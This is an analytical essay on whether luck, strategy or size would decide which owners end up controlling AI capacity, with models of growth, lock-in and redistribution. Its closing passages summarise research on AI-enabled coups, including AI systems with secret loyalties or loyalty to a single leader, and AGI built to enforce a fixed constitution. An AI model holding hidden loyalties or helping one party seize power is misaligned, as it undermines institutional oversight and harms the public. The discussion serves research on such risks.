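Earthquakes, elections and deaths from old age happen at the same rate however fast the economy grows. The next table assumes that all shocks are of this kind and gives each owner a volatility of 20 per cent a year. The last column uses the historical rate at which states have ended violently, very roughly 0.5 per cent a year.

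| Time for one doubling | Time for 44 doublings | 10% advantage ends ahead | 1% advantage ends ahead | A given state survives throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1,320 years | 62% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 44 years | 95% | 56% | 80% |
| 1 month | 3.7 years | over 99.9% | 71% | 98% |

If resources doubled every 30 years, something other than growth would almost certainly decide which states controlled them at the end. If they doubled every month, all 44 doublings would take less than four years, and most owners would not die of old age before the contest ended.

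Faster growth may change how many wars occur per year, though. A state that expects a rival to become twice as strong within a year has more reason to attack now than one that expects this to take 30 years. AI might also make attacks quicker to prepare. But large armies and new alliances still take time to assemble, so there would probably be more wars per year but fewer per doubling.

Delays also set an owner back further when growth is fast. If resources double every year, a court case that stops one owner from expanding for two years leaves it with a quarter of what it would have had. An owner with a 10 per cent advantage in growth rate would need 20 doublings to make up for that. At today's growth rates, the same delay would leave an owner only a few per cent smaller.

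### How fast the doublings might come

AI computing capacity already doubles in less than a year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to late 2025, doubling about every seven months, with a 90 per cent interval of six to eight months. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a longer doubling time of nine months for the period since 2024. The earlier estimate also covered 2023, when the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off roughly sixfold growth.

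The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. On the older trend, AI capacity doubled more than six times in under four years, while the five owners in the invented case needed fifty years for about six doublings.

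This growth must slow before AI uses all of the Sun's spare output. So far, AI has grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chip production, electricity and investment. Once it has most of these, it can grow only as fast as the rest of the economy can supply more.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast physical output could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Binder uses government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest rate at which factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves. Output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machines needed to build them.

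Better technology might allow much faster growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that a solar power system with thin panels, designed to last only a year, could produce enough energy to build a copy of itself in ten days to a month. But robots and chips have longer supply chains and might hold back the rest of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses examples from biology to suggest what might eventually be possible. Duckweed can double its mass in less than two days, and one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes, though an industrial economy would also have to build chip factories.

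Several bottlenecks could slow these doublings:

- Robots: Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 30 times current output, or five doublings, until suppliers expand.
- Chips: readers of *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, which gives the full version of Binder's calculation, objected that chip production may be too complex to expand so quickly. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. That is less reassuring for owners of AI, whose capacity consists largely of chips.
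- Research: *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that progress in AI itself could stall for lack of human researchers, data, or computing power for experiments and training. If research needs all of these together, having more of one will not make up for a shortage of another.
- Regulation: slow permits could delay new factories and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that any country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. If a country with 2 per cent of world output doubled every year while the others grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of the total in about six years.

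The first three bottlenecks lengthen the time between doublings without necessarily reducing the number of doublings, which leaves more time for wars and deaths to interfere. The last bottleneck is also an example of selection, because it would favour states willing to build quickly, unless others copied them or forced them to stop.

Economists have not settled how likely such growth is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine counterarguments and concluded that AI able to replace most human labour could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Davidson calls growth above 30 per cent a year plausible but far from certain. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have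 fewer children, and Davidson argues that AI systems could restore it by taking the place of additional people.

Growth could also end because owners decide they have enough. Each would decide this for itself, so they would not all stop at once. If one owner stopped after 13 doublings and a rival that started at the same size went on to 44, the rival would end up about two billion times as large.

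### How lock-in could end selection early

Competition may stop long before growth does. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises their argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make possible institutions that never change their aims.

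To make a constitution permanent, a dominant power would train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. It would then design its police and military machines to obey the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The working AGIs might change as they learned, so the power would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of the men who wrote the American constitution and asking them what they meant.

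MacAskill adds other ways goals could become permanent. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who don't want to live indefinitely could design successors who share their values. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a religious zealot could then remove their own ability to doubt.

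These technologies would keep owners' goals constant, but their shares could still change, so selection among them could continue. It would probably become more effective, because each owner would keep the same strategy and fewer deaths would interrupt the process. If the magnate never died or lost interest in planets, his holdings could keep growing faster than the foundation's until growth ended.

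Other kinds of lock-in would also fix the shares. Countries could sign a treaty and build military machines that obey it, provided each could inspect the others' AI closely enough to trust it. One owner could defeat or absorb all the others. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that no owner could take anything from the others, although owners with room to expand could still grow at different rates.

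If the five owners agreed to freeze their shares after five doublings, a 10 per cent advantage would have changed the ratio between two of them 1.4-fold instead of 21-fold. With the same shocks as before, the faster-growing owner would be ahead 71 per cent of the time. Fast growth makes such an early agreement harder to reach, because negotiations take time. If resources doubled every year, ten doublings would pass during ten years of talks, and selection would continue throughout.

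Settling space could also end selection early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take no more energy than the Sun gives off in a few minutes or hours. A civilisation that used a thousandth of the Sun's output could collect an hour's worth in about six weeks, and it would reach that level about ten doublings before it used all of the Sun's output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claimed them first could keep them, and later differences in growth at home would matter much less.

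A temporary hold on power might be enough to start the process. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. He does not claim any of this is certain, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

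Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in is so easy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it stops working well as everything around it changes. Immortality also doesn't imply that one power takes over, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Hanson thinks a takeover would require one AI to race far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

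Hanson's examples are good evidence that long life alone does not preserve goals. They are weaker evidence against the scheme with stored copies, because no firm can bring back its founder every year to check on the managers. That scheme could still fail, because the original AGI would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and a new leader with enough power could stop consulting it. The aliens matter little for selection among owners on Earth, because 44 doublings would take only about 1,300 years even at 30 years each.

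Hanson is more worried about attempts to prevent lock-in. MacAskill's book proposed limiting competition between countries to give humanity time to work out which values are best. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to impose such limits could lock in its own values, and that values would converge much faster under it than through competition. A treaty that froze the five owners' shares would carry the same risk if it relied on a single enforcer, since whoever controlled the enforcer could take the other owners' shares.

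## Whether the initial allocation of AI control decides the outcome

A treaty that froze the owners' shares of AI capacity would make the initial allocation final. Without a treaty, the initial allocation could still have a large effect on the outcome if selection is too weak to favor good strategies over bad ones. How large the effect is depends on whether luck, strategy or size changes the owners' shares the most.

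### Starting shares as lottery tickets

Suppose no owner has a better strategy than any other, and owners win and lose capacity from one another in fair bets. An owner's expected share next year is then the same as its share this year. *Structural Drift* describes this property in genes: the expected number of copies of a variant never changes, although random sampling eventually leaves the population with either all copies or none. If the contest ends with one owner holding everything, each owner's final share is either 1 or 0, so

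chance of ending with everything = expected final share = starting share

A policy that moves a tenth of all capacity from one owner to another therefore moves ten percentage points of the odds with it.

*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) analyses an economic model in which randomly chosen pairs of people toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth. One person ends up with practically everything, because the richer of any two can survive a longer run of losses. Suppose two owners hold 70 and 30 per cent of all AI capacity and stake a tenth of the smaller holding each time. If the smaller owner loses once and then wins once, its share falls from 30 to 27 per cent and recovers only to 29.7. Its share usually shrinks to almost nothing, but its rare successes are large enough to keep its average share at 30 per cent, so it has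 a 30 per cent chance of taking nearly everything.

The one-for-one rule between starting share and chance of fixation does not hold under selection. *A Tutorial of the Poisson Random Field Model in Population Genetics* derives the chance of fixation for a variant with an advantage. This chance approaches the variant's starting share as the advantage approaches zero. The next table uses Kimura's formula to show how much an extra 20 points of starting share would change a better strategy's chance of fixation. Ns is the strength of selection relative to drift.

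| Ns | Prevails from a 10% start | Prevails from a 30% start | Gain from the extra share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 1 | 21% | 52% | 31 points |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 32 points |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost none |

When the better strategy has only a moderate advantage, the starting share matters more than it does under pure luck, because a good strategy that starts with a small share can still die out by chance. The starting share becomes unimportant only when selection is strong.

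The rule also fails for permanent owners whose holdings all rise and fall by similar percentages. Suppose two owners start with 70 and 30 per cent, and each has a volatility of 20 per cent a year and the same long-run growth rate. The larger owner has a 91 per cent chance of being ahead after five years, 66 per cent after fifty and 55 per cent after five hundred. The head start matters less as chance gains and losses accumulate, so the initial allocation has the most influence if the contest ends soon.

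Shares might also hardly move. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. On this argument, once AI does all work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by working, and everyone has equally good investment advice and so earns the same return. The economy might grow spectacularly while each person's share stayed about the same. An owner with a fifth of all capacity would then keep about a fifth, rather than have a one-in-five chance of ending up with all of it.

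Even when owners earn equal returns, those who spend less gain share from those who spend more, which is why Trammell and Patel expect the heaviest savers to end up with nearly everything.

### Selection can choose only among the founders

Even perfect selection can favour only strategies that someone follows. The best strategy among a few founders is likely to be worse than the best among many.

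Suppose each founder's strategy is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of five draws is, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for the average of the largest of n draws:

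expected best ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If each founder is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the highest draw averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean with twenty founders and 2.5 with a hundred, so the first few additional founders raise it the most. All the draws fall below the mean one time in 32 with five founders, and practically never with a thousand.

If the average strategy grows by 8 per cent a year and the standard deviation across strategies is 1 percentage point, the best of five strategies grows by about 9.2 per cent a year and the best of 1,000 by about 11.2 per cent. After fifty years, an owner growing at 11.2 per cent would be about two and a half times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 9.2 per cent.

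Selection has even less variation to act on when founders resemble one another, as seems likely for AI companies that hire from the same pool of researchers. If their strategies have a correlation of one half, the best of five is only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

Competition favors the owner that grows fastest, whether or not its goals are good. Suppose someone could score the owners' goals on a similar scale, and that the scores had a correlation of r with growth. The fastest-growing owner's goals would then score 1.2r on average among five founders and 3.2r among a thousand. If r were −0.3, because generous owners grow more slowly, the winner's goals would average about a third of a standard deviation below the mean with five founders and nearly a full one below with a thousand. Having more founders would therefore increase selection's effect on goals, whether that effect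 is good or bad.

A small group of founders also leaves out some goals. If 5 per cent of possible owners care about wild animals, there is a 77 per cent chance that five randomly chosen founders will include no one who does. With a thousand founders, the chance is practically zero.

### When size itself brings faster growth

A head start matters far more if being larger makes an owner grow faster. Tom Davidson explores this possibility for countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative and tentative.

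At present, output doubles roughly every thirty years in many countries. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more AI systems and robots, so it would grow faster as it got bigger. He notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate significantly.

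His model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). That is impossible in reality, so the model can hold only until some physical limit slows growth.

Suppose k is 1 and two owners start at 1.1 and 1.0. The larger owner's output diverges at t = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when the smaller owner's output has reached only 1/(1 − 1/1.1) = 11.

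Real growth would stop before the moment of divergence, so the number of times the leader doubles matters more than when that moment would come. In the model, a leader that has doubled n times is 1 + 0.1 × 2ⁿ times as large as its rival.

| Doublings by the leader | Leader's size relative to its rival | Leader's share of their total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 64% |
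| 5 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 103 | 99% |

In Davidson's model, a 1 per cent head start would be enough for an owner to take 99 per cent of the total after about 13 doublings. By comparison, an owner that grows 10 per cent faster than its rival only doubles its size relative to that rival over ten doublings.

The leader does not need a better strategy to pull ahead, but luck in the early years can reverse the result. If a fire destroyed a tenth of the leader's capacity at the start, that capacity would fall from 1.1 to 0.99, and the rival would pull ahead instead.

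So far, the leading AI companies do not fit this pattern. Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI while it was smaller, and the difference in growth rates shrank after it overtook OpenAI. But both companies still depend on investors and human workers, so their growth is weak evidence about growth in a fully automated economy.

A report by RAND, an American research organisation, uses a related idea, "decisive economic advantage". In this account, an early lead in AGI becomes permanent only if capabilities, use in the real economy and reinvestment reinforce one another. An owner with the best AI but no factories to use it in might therefore lose its lead.

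### Four objections to runaway growth

Davidson considers four objections to the idea that the largest country would outgrow all the others.

If countries trade freely, each country's growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks this could happen. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

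A country that left the world market would lose output because it depends on goods and knowledge from other countries. No country has the whole semiconductor supply chain, for example, and America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

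Davidson finds the third objection, that technology spreads, fairly convincing. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Merely announcing a new kind of AI model can help rivals reproduce it. AI is also most useful when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany.

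How well copying works depends on how far behind the follower is and how fast the leader grows. If a follower is always six months behind, a leader that doubles every year is about 1.4 times its size, while one that doubles every month is 64 times its size. Followers with good AI could also copy faster, which would shorten the delay.

A leader could try to stop the copying, but this would mean giving up profitable sales, and domestic companies would resist. Obedient AI might remove that obstacle. Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy could block such sales. In that case, intent alignment would make it easier for one owner to outgrow the others.

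The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of a hundred equally rich people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Among five nearly equal owners, the same reasoning gives only partial protection. Three of them could exclude the other two. They could then stop, because if two of the three tried to exclude the third, the smaller of the pair would expect its larger partner to outgrow it next, so it should refuse. Five owners might become three even if all five think ahead. Davidson adds that a shared ideology or AI-enforced promises could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

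A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output because it had better technology would normally lose its lead once technology reached its limits and others caught up. But if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system before then, it would keep its advantage. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could claim much more than 60 per cent of space.

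He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance led by the United States that extended its export controls against authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether this effort will happen.

Davidson considers it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled every year, which he considers more realistic just after AGI, it would need almost nine years, and rivals would probably have comparable AI long before then.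 He later judged it more plausible that the machines could double fast enough if AI first improved its own software dramatically. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, but the government would have strong reasons to stop it.

### Whether markets would undo an early lead

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), doubt that early ownership has much effect on the outcome. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world economy today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up firms that become too powerful, as America did with Standard Oil.

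Standard Oil's history shows that a company can lose control of an industry, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company's owner loses wealth. An owner who sells an oilfield for a fair price has less oil but as much wealth as before, and can buy something else. When the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies. His family's relative decline came later, largely because the fortune was divided among heirs. Companies, states and a magnate who never died would not have to divide their wealth in this way.

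Full automation would also change who benefits from substitutes. Electric light replaced kerosene lamps because inventors and engineers outside Standard Oil could sell their ideas and their work. An essay on the website The Intelligence Curse argues that people would find it much harder to rise far above their starting resources if AI replaced human labour. If AI systems did the inventing, the profits from a substitute would probably go to whichever owner could afford the most AI systems. Competition could then move wealth between large owners, but it would rarely let someone who started with nothing become one.

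Antitrust law could still work, but the slowness of court cases would be a problem. The federal case against Standard Oil took about four and a half years. A company that doubled in size every year would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Some owners might also be foreign governments, which courts have no power to break up.

Goldstein and Salib do not assume full automation. They argue that people might keep well-paid jobs because AI systems would be busy with even more valuable work, or because customers prefer human service. Newcomers could then still save and start companies, and the Standard Oil example would be a better guide.

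Goldstein and Salib also make a political argument that does not depend on wages. If a few people owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax or expropriate them. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with oil-funded states, but Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own their oil and sell it abroad, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would still need its citizens' cooperation. If there were only five owners, though, the government would need the cooperation of very few citizens. The argument would then depend on elections continuing to decide who controls the police and the army.

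### Which policies would keep working under strong selection

A one-off transfer of AI capacity is most valuable when chance dominates, because it directly changes each owner's odds of ending up in control. If selection is strong, the effect of the transfer may fade unless it changes which owner has the faster-growing strategy.

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a bill to widen ownership of AI companies through a wealth fund, which would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Certain AI companies would have to give the fund half of their shares. A congressional report warned that courts might find this requirement unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

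A fund that held half of every company would be well protected against chance, because one company's loss would be another's gain. Selection among the companies would not reduce the fund's overall share of them either. But the fund would have little effect on the companies' goals if its shares carried no votes, and foreign owners could still outgrow the companies.

Giving each citizen a personal stake would create many more founders, but it would be more vulnerable to selection. If some households spent 3 percentage points more of their wealth each year than others, their holdings would halve relative to the others' every 23 years. A rule against selling the shares would slow this, but it would also stop people from using their wealth as they liked.

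Capital taxes work differently because governments collect them repeatedly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a capital tax that funds a basic income can distribute income as giving everyone capital would, provided the payments rise with total capital income. But the tax leaves ownership unchanged, so it does less to spread control over what AI systems do. The paper also predicts that a tax on AI services, such as a charge per token of text, will lose its effect in the long run, because AI software's share of income will shrink toward zero as hardware or human input becomes the scarce part of production.

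Redistribution can also counter an advantage of size. Boghosian and colleagues added redistribution to their coin-tossing model and made the richer person more likely to win, by an amount that depended on the difference in wealth. Once the advantage of wealth exceeded the rate of redistribution, one person came to hold a finite share of all wealth. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes the two forces as opposing taxes, one on the richest person and one on everybody else. According to *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), the richest person's share rises gradually as the advantage of wealth increases past this threshold, so a tax that falls slightly short does not immediately give one person everything.

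A wealth tax can limit concentration even when differences in growth matter more than chance, but it must be large relative to the growth gap. Suppose a government takes 5 per cent of the wealth of two owners each year and divides the money equally between them. If one owner's wealth grows 1 percentage point a year faster, its share of their combined wealth settles at about 55 per cent. With a gap of 15 points, its share settles at 86 per cent, and keeping it at 55 would require a tax fifteen times as heavy. Strong selection among countries would also erode the tax. If one country taxed wealth at 5 per cent a year and spent the money on consumption, the wealth of owners in an otherwise identical country without the tax would grow about twelvefold relative to that of the taxed owners over fifty years.

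When chance drives the outcome, antitrust matters because it can add owners with separate luck and goals. A break-up does not increase choice if the new companies keep the same shareholders and aims. When selection is strong, antitrust changes shares only temporarily. An owner that loses half its capacity needs decades to regain its position relative to a rival if it grows 1 percentage point a year faster, but less than five years if it grows 15 points faster.

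When larger owners grow faster, a break-up could be much more effective, since it removes the leader's advantage before it compounds. It could also put a rival in the lead. If a court split the owner that started at 1.1 into two owners that did not trade with each other, the rival at 1.0 would outgrow both. A government that feared a foreign rival would therefore hesitate to break up its own leading company.

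Shares might become permanent when owners claim resources in space, and rules for space would affect that stage. MacAskill warns in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) that the default may be "seizers keepers", where whoever reaches a resource first keeps it indefinitely. He suggests temporary limits on claims, which might take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone owns anything beyond the solar system. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even on a first-come basis, because common ownership discourages investment and very small shares make bargaining difficult.

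These rules would be valuable whether the leader got ahead by luck or by strategy, because they could stop a temporary leader from taking everything. They might matter most under strong selection, when the fastest-growing owner would probably arrive first, but that owner would also have the most to gain by breaking them. A delay without a rule for dividing space would only prolong selection.

Owners could more easily agree to divide space in advance if they expected chance to decide the contest. An owner with a fifth of all capacity could accept a guaranteed fifth of space instead of a one-in-five chance of everything. Most governments would prefer the guarantee. A magnate who valued each additional planet as much as the last would be indifferent, and an owner confident of outgrowing the others would refuse.

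Safeguards against seizures of power also matter whether or not chance dominates, because a coup can give one owner everything at once, however slowly selection works. MacAskill summarises research on three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI skilled at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The proposed remedies include AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup, military AI from several suppliers, and oversight by more than one branch of government.

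These safeguards would not stop an owner from peacefully outgrowing its rivals. Strong selection could also weaken the safeguards if checks and refusals slowed growth, because owners without them would gain ground. And an AI system can refuse to help its owner seize power only if its obedience has limits.
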